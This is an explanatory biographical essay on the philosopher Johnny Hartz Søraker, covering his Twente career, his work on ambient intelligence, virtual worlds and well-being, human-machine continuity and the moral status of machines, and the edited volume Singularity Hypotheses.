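# Johnny Hartz Søraker: from philosophy of technology at Twente to AI ethics at Google

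## Education, university posts and collaborators

Johnny Hartz Søraker is a Norwegian philosopher of technology who taught at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, before joining Google in 2017. He has been an AI ethicist there since 2020, according to Nordiske Mediedager's *Johnny Hartz Søraker*, a speaker biography from a Norwegian media conference. Philosophy of technology is the study of what technologies are, how they change human life and how people ought to design and use them. Søraker's career is of interest because he wrote about intelligent machines as an academic, then joined a company that builds them.

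### From Trondheim to Twente

Søraker comes from Trondheim. According to his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he studied psychology, philosophy and comparative literature for his first degree, then took a master's degree at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) on questions in the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. His master's thesis, from 2005, is about what it means to call humans and machines continuous with each other. He writes that he often bases his philosophy on psychological research, especially positive psychology, which studies happiness and what makes lives go well.

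For his doctorate he moved to Twente, where the philosopher Philip Brey supervised him. The funding came from a Vici grant, which the Dutch research council NWO gives to senior researchers for large projects. Brey's project ran from August 2006 to August 2011 and aimed to develop a better way of judging how the internet, video games and mobile phones affect the good life and the good society. According to the project description, the University of Twente's *Evaluating the Cultural Quality of New Media (NWO-VICI)*, existing discussions too often called new media good or bad "with little argument or proof". The first of the five subprojects asked what it means for the good life that more and more of the things people use and care about are virtual, according to *New Media and the Quality of Life*, a page by 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities.

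Søraker's dissertation, *The Value of Virtual Worlds and Entities* (2010), takes up that question for places like Second Life. He defended it on 23 April 2010 "met lof", the Dutch mark of distinction, with part of his four years of funding unspent. The remainder paid for a short postdoctoral post, and on 1 September 2010 he became assistant professor in the same department. (Nordiske Mediedager has him as an associate professor. His own profile and the university's later announcements all have assistant professor.)

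Søraker seems to have taught a lot, on a wide range of subjects. *About virtual worlds* (2013), a blog post that reproduces his publication list with his permission, ends with eight titles that look like the names of his courses. They include Technology and Quality of Life and Computer Ethics, as one would expect, but also History of Psychology, Philosophy of Psychology and Professional Ethics for Psychologists. He won the Twente teacher of the year award in 2012, according to a short biography from the Social Trends Institute. *From academic philosophy to Google*, Reyes's report for the university's news site on a lecture Søraker gave there in 2018, quotes him telling the audience at the start, "I can't stay on script for the life of me." Reyes treats the digressions and jokes that followed as familiar.

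### The kind of philosophy Twente did

Brey received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1995, joined Twente in 1996 and became full professor of philosophy of technology there in October 2007. A year later he gave an inaugural lecture that also serves as a manifesto for the department. Much of what Søraker wrote in these years is easier to understand in light of that lecture.

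In *Technology and Everything of Value*, Brey (2008) describes the history of philosophy of technology as a series of overcorrections. Enlightenment thinkers such as Francis Bacon expected technology to bring mastery over nature, freedom and comfort. Between about 1920 and 1980, philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Herbert Marcuse saw it as a force that had escaped human control and was making life worse. From the 1980s on, younger philosophers found this view too gloomy and too general, because their predecessors had treated technology as one thing and rarely looked at particular machines. Some began to describe what engineers know and how they design. Others took up applied ethics and asked whether a given technology violates people's rights or harms them.

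Brey thinks both of these successors leave something out, because description alone makes no judgement and applied ethics judges only on moral grounds. His example is online shopping. People who buy on the internet go into town less often, and city life loses some of its cohesion. An ethicist who looks only for violated principles has to call this change neutral, because nobody has wronged anybody. Brey still wants to be able to say whether it is good or bad, so he thinks philosophers also have to consider cultural, political, economic, ecological and prudential value. Prudential value is what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right.

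Brey anticipates the objection that ethics, properly understood, already covers all this. He answers that this may be true in theory, but in practice applied ethicists pay little attention to the quality of life. A harder problem is how to weigh so many values against each other. Brey proposes measuring them all by well-being, arguing that privacy or a strong economy would be worth little if it did not help people live good lives. Yet he grants that people disagree about what a good life is, and says that philosophers in a pluralist society should work with several conceptions of it while criticising the faults of each. This is more a research programme than a method, and it leaves open what to do when two respectable conceptions of the good life lead to opposite judgements of the same device.

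The department's descriptive work focused on particular objects. Brey's examples include the alarm that nearly forces a driver to fasten the seat belt, and the round conference table, which encourages everyone to speak because nobody sits at its head. He lists the lives people lead in virtual worlds as one of the subjects of the Vici project, and asks whether friendships formed there can be as good as others. Virtual worlds are computer-simulated environments, usually three-dimensional and shared, in which people act and meet through a represented self. A footnote names Søraker as one of the project's six researchers, and he later wrote an article on that question about friendship.

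### Inferring what people want from what they do

Søraker's first publication with Brey appeared in December 2007, while Søraker was still a doctoral researcher. It was about ambient intelligence, a vision then popular among engineers, in which computers are hidden in walls and furniture and respond to people without waiting for a command. Ambient intelligence combines ubiquitous computing, which embeds computers in everyday surroundings, with intelligent user interfaces, which use sensors and algorithms to learn a person's habits and adapt to the situation.

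In *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour*, Søraker and Brey (2007) distinguish three ways a device can link what people do to what they want. The manufacturer can fix the link in advance, as with the Clapper, a switch that turns the lights on when someone claps. The user can set it up, for instance by recording a voice command on a phone. Or the device can infer the link by monitoring the user. Mark Weiser, the computer scientist who pioneered ubiquitous computing, imagined a bedroom that would take restless rolling in the morning as a sign that the sleeper would soon want coffee.

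Søraker and Brey worry mainly about devices that adapt themselves by observing the user. A person at a keyboard decides what she wants and tells the machine, whereas a self-adapting device works out what she wants from her behaviour. It can do this reliably only if behaviour alone reveals desire. They point out that classical behaviourists believed this, but most psychologists and philosophers of mind have given up that view.

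Their example is someone reaching for a cup of coffee on a table. She may want coffee, but that desire moves her hand only together with beliefs, such as that the black liquid is coffee, that it is not poisoned and that it will not burn her. Or she may want the cup, fear that a nearby child will spill it, or want tea and think the cup contains it. An observer who sees only her hand cannot tell these cases apart, and if a kitchen responded by brewing another pot, that would be the right response only in the first case. Nor does sitting still show that she does not want coffee, since she may want it badly but think it is scalding.

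From this they draw four practical problems for designers.

Søraker and Brey expect people to start adapting to the machine. If a device misreads vague or subtle behaviour, its owner learns to act in ways it can read, much as a dog owner learns to give short, clear commands. They also draw on behaviourism, which has failed as an explanation of the mind but whose account of conditioning still predicts fairly well how rewards change habits. A device that gives off pleasing sounds or lights may therefore train its user, and the habit may carry over to situations without a device. Søraker and Brey are especially concerned about children.

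A device that learns one person's tastes also works best when only that person uses it. They observe that any television encourages people to sit still, but one that has learned a single viewer's preferences over months encourages that viewer to watch alone, because watching with others makes the profile less accurate. They acknowledge that this isn't true of every device, since a heating system can settle on a temperature between two people's preferences, and some devices can store several profiles.

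Gestures and facial expressions mean different things in different cultures, so a system built around one culture's habits may serve people from other cultures badly or push them to conform. A manual override is of limited help, because constantly correcting a device defeats the purpose if it is supposed to need no attention. Many people would also not learn to use the override, just as many never learned to program their video recorders. Those people would go along with whatever the system required, while in a shared building the technically confident would set it up to suit themselves.

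Søraker and Brey report no experiments, and their argument depends on the coffee cup example and on the strength of the case against behaviourism. Their most contestable claim is that designers of such systems presuppose a behaviourist theory. An engineer could answer that a thermostat which learns when people come home needs no theory of the mind and only has to be right most of the time. Søraker and Brey half concede this when they limit the presupposition to "the application domain in question", which suggests that their objection is strongest where the desires are complicated and mistakes have serious consequences. Their assumption that the artificial intelligence behind these interfaces was unlikely to exceed that of most pets is plainly out of date, and their worry about people simplifying their behaviour for a machine of limited intelligence partly depends on it. The coffee cup example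 still holds, because the same hand movement fits several desires even if a more capable system can take in more of the context and guess better.

They want designers to consider, before a device is built, what behaviour it requires and how strongly it may reinforce that behaviour. They do not claim that ambient intelligence must produce unwanted behaviour, or that it is always wrong for a technology to encourage some kinds of behaviour.

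### Mapping the field

Søraker's largest joint work is Brey and Soraker (2009), *Philosophy of computing and information technology*, a handbook chapter of almost seventy pages in a volume on technology and engineering. In *A Précis of Philosophy of Computing and Information Technology*, a summary for the newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, they explain how they divided the field. Philosophy of artificial intelligence and philosophy of computing are the oldest parts, established in the 1960s and 1970s. Computer ethics emerged in the 1980s, philosophy of the internet and new media in the 1990s, and a separate philosophy of computer science at the end of that decade. They wrote for computer scientists as well as philosophers and showed, for instance, that proofs about what no computer can calculate matter to working programmers. The ethics section closes with value-sensitive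 design, an approach that tries to build moral and social values into software from the start.

Some philosophers had announced a "computational turn", in which computers would change how philosophy is done. Brey and Søraker think the idea has perhaps been overstated, because most work in the field applies philosophy to computers and much less applies computing to philosophy. The chapter's abstract comes close to contradicting this when it describes computing as arguably the technology with the deepest impact on philosophy.

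With Charles Ess, a specialist in digital media ethics then at Aarhus University, and May Thorseth, a philosopher at NTNU, Søraker edited a special issue of *Etikk i praksis*, the Nordic journal of applied ethics. They invited articles on the ethics of mobile phones and of computing embedded in everyday things. In their introduction, *Mobile/ubiquitous computing* (2010), they ask whether talk of a technological revolution helps ethical thinking, and they suspect that it may do harm by suggesting that existing moral ideas can't deal with the new problems. The articles gave this view some support. One, on phone manners, found that people were already working out when a call may interrupt a conversation. Another argued that old principles for balancing privacy against the public's right to information still applied to mobile devices, and a third that what looks like reckless self-exposure on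 Facebook resembles the way friends have always kept an eye on one another.

A handful of articles is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and the editors, Ess and Thorseth, hedge theirs. They do not deny that a revolution may be under way or that it could badly strain existing ethics, but they note that the changes brought by the printing press took some three centuries to unfold. Ess also co-edited a 2007 volume that contains Søraker's chapter on the moral status of information, and Ess and Thorseth edited a 2011 collection that contains Søraker's taxonomy of virtual worlds.

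### Well-being, and the way out

In July 2012 Søraker helped organise a two-day conference on well-being at Twente, which led to an anthology. He is listed first among its five editors. The others were Brey; Pak-Hang Wong, who had been on the Vici project and had since moved to Oxford; Jan-Willem van der Rijt, a political philosopher at Bayreuth; and Jelle de Boer, a philosopher at Delft.

The introduction to *Well-Being in Contemporary Society* (2015), edited by Søraker, van der Rijt and colleagues, starts from Jeremy Bentham's view that governments should take happiness as their standard. Critics replied that nobody can measure happiness and that people know best what is good for them. The editors believe that research has weakened both objections, because psychologists now have several ways of measuring how people feel about their lives, and their studies show that people are surprisingly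 bad at securing their own well-being. The editors ask four questions of anyone who wants to act on this research: what well-being is, whether a proposed intervention can work given how human minds work, whether it is politically possible, and whether it is morally permissible. They adapted the last three from the political philosopher John Rawls, and they insist that the fourth is separate because a government that can make people happier may still have no right to do it.

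Only three of the twelve chapters are mainly about technology: "persuasive" devices that nudge users towards better conduct, mood-enhancing drugs, and computer games meant to increase empathy. The book belongs more to the study of happiness than to the philosophy of technology, and shows how far Søraker's work on well-being had moved beyond virtual worlds.

His last joint publications with Brey were more practical. 4TU.Ethics' *Philip Brey* lists two reports they wrote for European Union research projects. The first, from 2014, is a 52-page review of debates about responsible research and innovation relevant to industry. The second, from 2015, is a shorter study of how ethics assessment is done in information technology. On 12 December 2016 the University of Twente (2016) announced that Søraker was leaving to become a policy specialist at Google.

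## Virtual worlds and the good life

In his dissertation, Søraker asks when activities in virtual worlds make people's lives better and when they make them worse. According to its abstract, reproduced in *About virtual worlds*, more than 40 million people were then active in places such as Second Life and the online game World of Warcraft, where they did business, built homes and fell in love. Søraker considers sensory pleasure, love and friendship, activities that demand skill, and the sense that life has meaning. For each, he asks what psychological research on happiness implies about the value of virtual worlds. He wanted to help readers better judge what part such worlds should have in a good life.

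### Inside the world and outside it

In *Virtual entities, environments, worlds and reality*, Søraker (2011) suggested definitions for the terms in the title. His paper on friendship, *How shall I compare thee?* (Søraker, 2012), limited the term "virtual world" to persistent environments whose users communicate through avatars, the graphical figures that represent them. The avatars, and the chairs or swords they use, would be examples of virtual entities. Søraker left Facebook out because friends there often know each other elsewhere too, which makes it hard to tell virtual friends from actual ones.

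The same year he published an article in *Metaphilosophy* on what he called the "intravirtual" and the "extravirtual". In its abstract, on PhilPeople, he argues that virtual worlds need a new philosophical framework. The philosophers Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek had classified people's relations with technologies (we look through glasses, for instance, but read a thermometer), and Søraker thinks this classification doesn't work for the internet.

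Taken literally, his two terms separate what lies within a virtual world from what lies outside it. In many such worlds, other users will rob or kill an avatar left idle, which is an event inside the world. When one avatar rapes another, the act also takes place inside the world, but a person at a keyboard feels the distress. The question about well-being is always partly about that person, because the life that goes well or badly is hers and not the avatar's.

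### A theory of well-being in five words

Hedonism is the view that a person's well-being consists of pleasure minus pain. Its critics cite cases of false pleasure. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, and expected most of us to refuse to plug in. Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies contented, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, that his children only pretended to be fond of him and that his business partner was robbing the firm. If these lives are worse than they feel, well-being must depend on something besides pleasure, and the pleasures of virtual worlds would be suspect too.

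Søraker's answer in the dissertation is a theory he named Confidence Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism. In *I Am Confident About My Friend*, a Twente master's thesis that Søraker supervised, Heyns (2016) explains the theory in detail and tries to fill its gaps.

*Hedonism* keeps the basic idea that only pleasure and pain count towards well-being.

Søraker takes the *attitudinal* part of his account from the philosopher Fred Feldman, for whom the pleasure that counts is taking pleasure in something, whether or not it comes with a pleasant sensation. Feldman's example is a motorcyclist under anaesthetic who has no sensations but is delighted to have survived a crash. This view of pleasure helps the case for virtual worlds, which offer few bodily sensations but plenty of things to be pleased about.

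*Intrinsic* limits the count to pleasure people take in something for its own sake. If someone is pleased about a pay rise only because she is looking forward to the holiday it will buy, she takes intrinsic pleasure in the holiday alone, and counting her pleasure in the pay rise as well would count the same good twice.

*Confidence Adjusted* is Søraker's addition. Feldman had shown that a hedonist could accommodate the deceived businessman by discounting pleasures taken in things that are false. In Heyns's example, true pleasures count double, so if learning to skydive is worth 10 units of well-being, learning it in Nozick's machine with the same enjoyment is worth only 5. But truth is a fact about the world rather than anyone's state of mind, so it is doubtful whether a theory with this discount is still hedonism. Søraker replaces truth with confidence. How much a pleasure contributes depends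 partly on how confident the person is that it corresponds to something real and will last, and, in love or friendship, that the other person feels the same. On this view, a skydiver in the machine who suspects nothing would get the full 10.

This keeps everything that matters inside the mind, but it also means that the deceived businessman is as well off as he thinks, provided he never doubts. Heyns accepts this and argues that we pity the man because we can't quite believe he would notice nothing, and someone who half-notices would be less confident and so less happy. Søraker also points out that self-deception tends to erode confidence. These points explain why deception usually harms people, but they give no reason to reject the view that even a perfect deception would harm the businessman.

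Some evidence suggests that the intuition is weaker than it looks. Heyns describes an experiment in which Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, then asked whether they would like to leave. Only about half chose to leave if they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco outside the machine, and an overwhelming majority wanted to stay if they were inmates of a maximum-security prison. The apparent preference for reality may partly be a preference for the life one already has.

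Heyns is more worried about confidence itself, which Søraker never defines precisely. Heyns takes it to mean a reasonable expectation of success, but then has to say what makes an expectation reasonable. If no justification is needed, people can protect their well-being by refusing to look at the evidence. If they must keep testing their beliefs, they may destroy what they are testing, since constantly testing a friend may end the friendship. Confidence is also hard to separate from the pleasure it is supposed to adjust. Doubts about a friend already spoil the enjoyment of her company, so discounting that enjoyment for doubt would seem to penalise the same doubt twice. Heyns calls the proposal "more a theory sketch than a full theory", which seems right.

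### What the case against virtual goods assumes

Critics often say that people should stick to the real version of a good thing because the virtual one is inferior. In slides from 2014, Søraker lists six assumptions behind this claim: that the good in question really is good, that its virtual form is easier to get, that the real form is better, that we should follow a maximin strategy, that the virtual form tends to replace the real one, and that it has opportunity costs. He continued the comparison in *V(x) vs. R(x)*, an October 2015 talk in Berlin on relationships and well-being in virtual worlds. His 2012 paper on friendship shows how much the critics' claim depends on several of these assumptions.

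Few people doubt that friendship is good, and the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman found that very happy people practically always have good social relationships. The value of fame or beauty is less certain. Søraker suggests that someone who tries the virtual version may discover that the real thing wasn't worth pursuing, in which case the virtual version was useful to her even though it was an inferior substitute.

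Many people find it easier to make virtual friends, because age, looks, disability and distance matter less. An easier way to make friends would normally be good, so this is a problem only if virtual friendships are worse and crowd out better ones. If virtual friends were as hard to find as any others, there would be no widespread problem. Søraker compares this to discovering that Venus is made of gold, which would not threaten the value of gold on Earth as long as the gold on Venus was much harder to get.

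Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty by picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule does not obviously support the critics. Under maximin, people should hold out for actual friends if the worst outcome is a life of shallow online contacts, but someone who might otherwise have no friends should accept virtual ones. People who care more about the best possible outcome than the worst have no reason to use maximin. Heyns, discussing the same choice in connection with trust, thinks neither attitude is better in general.

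The assumption about replacement matters most, because without it virtual friends are simply additional friends. Søraker cites a 2009 survey by Keith Hampton and colleagues, which found that social isolation in America had hardly changed since 1985 and that internet users tended to have more diverse social networks. He also cites a report that total screen time was very similar across age groups, and infers that computers mostly take time from television. This evidence is indirect at best, because the report did not show whether time with friends changed. An earlier study had found that heavy internet users lose contact with the people around them. Søraker discounts it because it did not indicate how large the loss was, but he acknowledges that many other studies suggest the same. He concludes only that nobody can take replacement for granted.

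He also notices that critics apply the idea selectively. They fear that virtual friendship will replace actual friendship, but that virtual violence will encourage actual violence. The reverse might happen instead, with virtual communities encouraging people to join actual ones and virtual violence replacing actual violence. People who witness a virtual rape may even better understand how terrible the actual crime is. Søraker doesn't claim that these more hopeful effects are the ones that occur, and he doubts that any single pattern holds for everything. Still, his argument is a good reply to critics who pick whichever effect makes the technology look worse.

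Time spent in a virtual world is taken from other activities, even if nobody loses a friend. Søraker quotes figures showing that Second Life users spent an average of 760 minutes (almost thirteen hours) a week there. He uses such figures to show that people in virtual worlds give each other their full attention, unlike people who answer messages while doing something else. But whether that time is well spent depends on what the person would otherwise have done.

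### Are virtual friends worse friends?

That leaves the assumption that actual friendship is better. Søraker tests it with the principle, usually attributed to Aristotle, that two things can differ in value only if there is a significant difference between them that is relevant to their value. The philosophers Dean Cocking and Steve Matthews had proposed such a difference in 2000. They argued that friends get to know each other largely through what they reveal without meaning to. A man who thinks three deadlocks on his front door are prudent won't describe himself online as paranoid, but a friend who visits will see him fussing over the locks. Online, people can control how they appear, so their friends know only an edited version of them.

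Søraker replies that the control is incomplete. Users draw conclusions from delayed answers, outbursts, turns of phrase and the time of day someone logs on. More importantly, people may volunteer more about themselves online than in person. In Nick Yee's survey of 30,000 users of virtual worlds, about 30 per cent said they had told virtual friends secrets or personal problems they had never told their real-life friends. In an experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, people randomly assigned to talk over the internet expressed what they saw as their true selves better than people who met face to face.

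The experiment is the stronger evidence, because random assignment rules out the possibility that only unusually open people talk online. Yee's figure is harder to interpret, because people also confide in strangers on trains, knowing they will never see them again, without becoming friends. Søraker also suggests that what people choose to tell and what they reveal unintentionally may be different kinds of knowledge, so more of one may not make up for less of the other.

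Other differences count against virtual friends. Virtual worlds offer only sight and sound, so friends there can't share a meal or a hug. Users start out wary of one another, and trust takes longer to build. James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis, who followed a large social network for twenty years, found that happiness spreads between people who live close to each other and concluded that it needs physical proximity to spread. Søraker thinks the lack of proximity may be an important disadvantage that the debate had overlooked.

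Søraker concludes that virtual friendship is not necessarily inferior in itself, but tends to bring fewer of the other benefits of having friends. Someone who can easily meet people in person has more to lose by staying online than someone who can't. For some people, virtual friends may be the only realistic way to have the relationships that great happiness seems to require.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Helliwell and Huang (2013), in *Comparing the Happiness Effects of Real and On-Line Friends*, analysed a survey of 5,000 Canadians recruited online. Doubling the number of real-life friends was associated with the same increase in well-being as a 50 per cent rise in income, while the size of people's online networks had almost no correlation with well-being. The study was not a reply to Søraker. It doesn't refute him either, because it covered online networks in general, and an average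 correlation near zero could hide a benefit for isolated people. But it makes it harder to believe that online friends are usually a good substitute for real-life ones.

Heyns responds to Søraker's work and tries to restate Cocking and Matthews's objection in terms of confidence. On this view, online friendship is worse only to the extent that people can't be as confident in it, and equal confidence would remove any relevant difference. This goes further than the 2012 paper, where the lack of meals and hugs counts against virtual friends however much one trusts them. The wider dispute about authenticity continues in Speer's *The Good Life+* (2025), which starts from the premise that classical accounts deny virtual worlds can provide authentic experiences.

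### From happiness research to recommendations

Søraker thinks ethicists should care about happiness because technologies can change people's lives without anyone doing wrong. His example is television, which transformed daily life, though it would be odd to accuse its inventors of wrongdoing. Brey had made the same point about online shopping. Their colleague Wong also complained, in *Information Technology, the Good and Modernity*, that computer ethicists often neglect prudential value.

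In 2012 Søraker published an "early outline" of a method he called Prudential-Empirical Ethics of Technology. According to an author biography at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, he was developing his use of positive psychology into a comprehensive methodology under that name. In a passage from the outline that Heyns quotes, Søraker proposes that philosophers should make recommendations by saying that something tends to increase most people's well-being, "so it might be worth trying".

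The friendship paper illustrates how this works in practice. Søraker first rules out anything morally impermissible, because the happiness something brings is irrelevant if getting it requires using another person as a mere means. He then asks what the technology might replace and how the two differ, and looks for psychological research on whether those differences affect well-being. This gives readers a set of considerations to weigh against their own circumstances. In June 2015 he applied the method to autonomous cars in a conference talk, *Beyond right and wrong*.

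One objection is that findings about happiness can't settle what is good for people. Alexandrova (2012) described the general problem in *Reasoning about well-being*, a talk at Cambridge that was not about Søraker. Psychologists can define and measure something they call well-being, but they still need a normative argument to show that what they measure is reasonably close to something worth pursuing.

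Søraker's theory of well-being is the obvious place to look for that argument, and it suits the method because pleasure and confidence are both states of mind, which researchers can at least ask people about. No questionnaire could establish whether the businessman's family really loves him. But the studies Søraker cites measured things like happiness and positive emotion, not pleasure adjusted for confidence, and without a definition of confidence it is unclear how anyone would measure that. The studies also wouldn't persuade someone who rejects hedonism and thinks being deceived is bad for the businessman however happy he says he is.

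## Intelligent machines, moral status and the singularity volume

Before his work on well-being, Søraker asked how machines compare with people. His master's thesis at NTNU discusses the claim by Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, that humans are continuous with machines just as they are with animals and the world at large. According to the thesis abstract on PhilPeople, Søraker mainly wanted a framework for relating human beings to anything that shares some of their properties, rather than an answer to whether humans are unique.

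### What it means to be continuous

Mazlish thought science had already closed three supposed gaps. Copernicus closed the one between the Earth and the rest of the universe, Darwin the one between humans and animals, and Freud the one between rational and irrational people. Mazlish thought the gap between humans and machines would be the fourth to close.

In 2009 Søraker wrote a conference abstract on the technological singularity, the conjectured point at which self-improving machines leave human intelligence far behind, and described it as an "upgrading/degrading continuity". He may have written the abstract for a European conference on computing and philosophy in Barcelona that July, which had a singularity track, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers*. He developed the idea at greater length in *Is there a continuity between man and machine?*, written for a symposium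 in Birmingham in July 2012 (Søraker, 2012). He wrote there that the idea had "resisted precision, hence publication, for more than 10 years", and he asked readers to treat the paper as work in progress. In 2014 he published a journal article in *Philosophy and Technology* whose abstract opens with the same question in almost the same words. The definitions that follow are from the 2012 paper.

Continuity matters to ethics because of a principle Søraker also applied to friendship, that unequal treatment needs a relevant and significant difference to justify it. But people are inconsistent about which differences count. Scientists who experiment on animals assume that animals are similar enough to humans for the results to be useful but different enough for the experiments to be permissible.

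Søraker reads Mazlish as treating two things as continuous if the same scientific framework explains both. Copernicus, for instance, showed that the Earth and the heavens do not need separate theories. Søraker likes this approach because it resembles Alan Turing's. Turing asked whether a human judge could tell a computer's answers from a person's, rather than trying to list the properties a computer must have to be intelligent. Philosophers writing about moral status, by contrast, usually look for a decisive property, such as sentience or a will to live.

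Mazlish's test is too broad, because if physics can in principle explain everything that exists, then humans are continuous with light bulbs, supernovae and clouds. Søraker therefore replaces the single framework with a set of "levels of explanation", each a more or less coherent body of principles, concepts and models that relates causes to effects. Physics is one level, and behaviourism, which explains conduct by stimulus and response, is another. Two kinds of entity are continuous if and only if an adequate understanding of their nature and properties requires the same set of levels.

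"Requires" can mean two things here. Søraker calls a continuity or discontinuity ontological if the way an entity exists means that no lower level could explain it, even in principle. He calls it epistemological if a lower level could explain the entity in principle but people need the higher one in practice. Someone who believes that consciousness is something over and above the physical brain would see an ontological discontinuity between conscious and non-conscious beings. Someone who believes that conscious states are physical, but too complicated to explain in physical terms, would see only an epistemological one.

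Søraker illustrates the scheme with the following table, in which the levels are placeholders that he expects readers to dispute.

| Level required | Humans | Other animals | Intelligent machines | Other inanimate objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Yes | No | No | No |
| Behaviourist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computational | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

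He wants to connect these levels with moral status, by which he means the standing of an entity whose well-being moral agents are obliged to consider. The more levels an entity requires, the more ways there are to harm it. A rock can only suffer something like entropy, while a computational system can also lose its ability to sustain itself. Harm at the behaviourist level includes pain, and at the psychological level it includes offence and the loss of liberty, dignity or privacy.

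He explains animal experiments the same way. Humans and animals share the levels that make the results valid, but not the levels that matter for the ethics. But he places pain at the behaviourist level, which animals also have in the table. The scheme can therefore explain why people, unlike rats, are wronged when someone reads their diary, but it gives no reason to think that hurting a rat is permissible.

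### Applying the framework to a neural network

Two discontinuous kinds of entity can become continuous in two ways. In a "downgrading" continuity, one of them loses a level. If the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had explained people entirely by conditioning, humans would have lost their psychological level and joined the other animals. In an "upgrading" continuity, one of them gains a level, as when a machine becomes so complex that nobody can explain it without psychology. Either change would make humans and machines continuous, but only the first implies that humans are nothing but machines.

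Søraker thought that one upgrade had already happened. A complete list of a large neural network's weights often does not explain why the network produces a particular output, so people explain the output by how the network was conditioned. Because this explanation is behaviourist, he concluded that advanced networks and non-human animals were already continuous, at least epistemologically.

His example applies even better to a present-day language model whose developers trained it on people's ratings of its answers. A physical description of the currents in its chips does little to explain why the model apologises so often, and neither does a computational description of arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. The useful explanation may be that raters preferred apologetic answers, so training made apologies more likely. To count as continuous with humans, the model would also have to behave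 in ways that nobody could adequately explain without psychological terms such as "believes" or "wants". It isn't enough that users find those terms convenient.

The implications for the model's moral status are less clear. If levels of explanation required only in practice are enough, researchers who found a manageable computational explanation of the model would lower its moral status without changing anything in it. If only levels required in principle count, the language model is on a par with a pocket calculator, but humans also lose their psychological level if conscious states are physical states. Søraker does not say which kind of continuity should settle moral questions, and neither seems to work on its own. A behaviourist explanation also does not show that the model feels pain, since a "reward" in training is a number used to adjust other numbers.

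Søraker acknowledges that the approach is "fraught with problems", above all because it needs a theory of scientific explanation that he does not provide. These problems weaken his definitions more than his distinction between upgrading and downgrading. People who object to comparing humans with machines often fear that the comparison will diminish humans, and he shows that it does not have to.

### Moral status through relations

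In the book chapter *The moral status of information and information technologies* (Søraker, 2007), Søraker considered whether people should sometimes value information and information technology as ends in themselves. He drew on classical Western and East Asian philosophy to question why most theories of moral status exclude everything that is not alive.

His answer is a relational theory, based on properties that a thing has only in relation to something else. The chapter's abstract lists two, constitutivity and irreplaceability, but doesn't define them. In the ordinary sense of the words, a thing is constitutive of someone if it is part of what makes her who she is, and irreplaceable if nothing else could take its place.

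A woman with a failing memory might have kept a digital diary for thirty years and depend on it to know who her friends are and what she has promised them. The diary is arguably part of her identity, and no other diary could replace it. Deleting it would be more like injuring her than breaking her kettle. On a theory of this kind, other people therefore have a reason to protect the diary itself and not treat it merely as a tool.

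Oddly, a digital thing can stop being irreplaceable, because it can be copied perfectly. If the woman makes a backup, the original file becomes replaceable, and so does the laptop that holds it. The theory therefore seems to apply better to the information than to the machine.

A more serious objection is that something can matter enormously to a person without having a moral claim of its own. The claim here belongs to the woman. Deleting her diary would wrong her, but it is hard to see how it could wrong the diary. If she died and nobody else cared about the diary, no one would be left to complain about its deletion.

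A defender could borrow a distinction from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argued in 1983 that people can value a thing for its own sake even though its value comes from its relation to them. This may show that the diary is an end and not just a means, but it does not show that the diary has moral status in Søraker's sense, which requires a well-being that others can take into account. His later theory of well-being makes the problem worse, because it counts only pleasure and pain, which a diary cannot feel.

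Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) go further than Søraker did in moving away from properties. They reject the idea that moral status derives from an entity's own properties, and look instead at interactions, relationships and context. Søraker had thanked Mark Coeckelbergh, among others, for comments on his 2012 continuity paper, and David Gunkel co-edited the proceedings in which it appeared. Søraker kept the idea that some property must ground moral status and changed only the kind of property. In the 2012 paper he cited his relational chapter as an overview from a "property-based perspective". This gives his theory an advantage, because people can be wrong about whether something is irreplaceable. If moral status depends on how a society relates to machines, it is harder to say what would make the whole society wrong about it.

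Torrance (2014) makes a similar point against views that base moral status on social attribution. People may well come to give artificial agents moral roles because of how they appear, but what those agents can actually experience is a separate question. The same point counts against Søraker's theory and a more recent, related theory by Wang. Wang's *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* bases the moral status of social robots on their irreplaceability in networks of social relations, but a robot companion could be irreplaceable to its owner and still have no experiences.

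### *Singularity Hypotheses*

Søraker edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) with Amnon Eden, James Moor and Eric Steinhart. The plan seems to have come from Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, since he had already put nearly the same questions to a conference track in Munich (Eden 2010). Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, helped found computer ethics. Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University, had written about transhumanism and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who is prominent in the book's history of the singularity idea. Søraker brought his work on humans and machines, but his part in the book is harder to trace because he signed none of the essays or replies.

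Eden, Steinhart, David Pearce and Moor (2013) wrote the overview chapter, so the volume is not evidence that Søraker held any particular view on the singularity. In his own papers, he takes the possibility of human-like machines seriously without predicting them. The 2012 continuity paper allows that there may be good reasons to maintain a discontinuity between humans and machines. It also suggests, without giving a date or probability, that closing the discontinuity may take a scientific revolution, such as a quantum-mechanical theory that explains consciousness and allows people to build conscious machines.

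Eden and colleagues wanted the book to turn loose forecasts about the singularity into a "coherent and falsifiable" conjecture. Writers on the subject disagreed about what the singularity was, what would cause it and when it would happen. Some expected software to become superintelligent through an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Others expected people to enhance themselves until they were no longer recognisably human. The editors sent contributors fifteen questions, including what is accelerating, how anyone could measure it, and whether evidence could refute the conjecture.

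They succeeded only in part. The overview identifies two elements common to every version: accelerating growth in some quantity and a resulting break in human history. These work well for deciding which essays belong in the book, but each contributor must still say which quantity is growing and what would count as a break. In the first essay, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon carefully define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, relative to the resources used, and then claim that there is "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100. Nothing that happens before 2100 could refute this claim, and if the century ended without such an AI, they could still say that the chance had been substantial.

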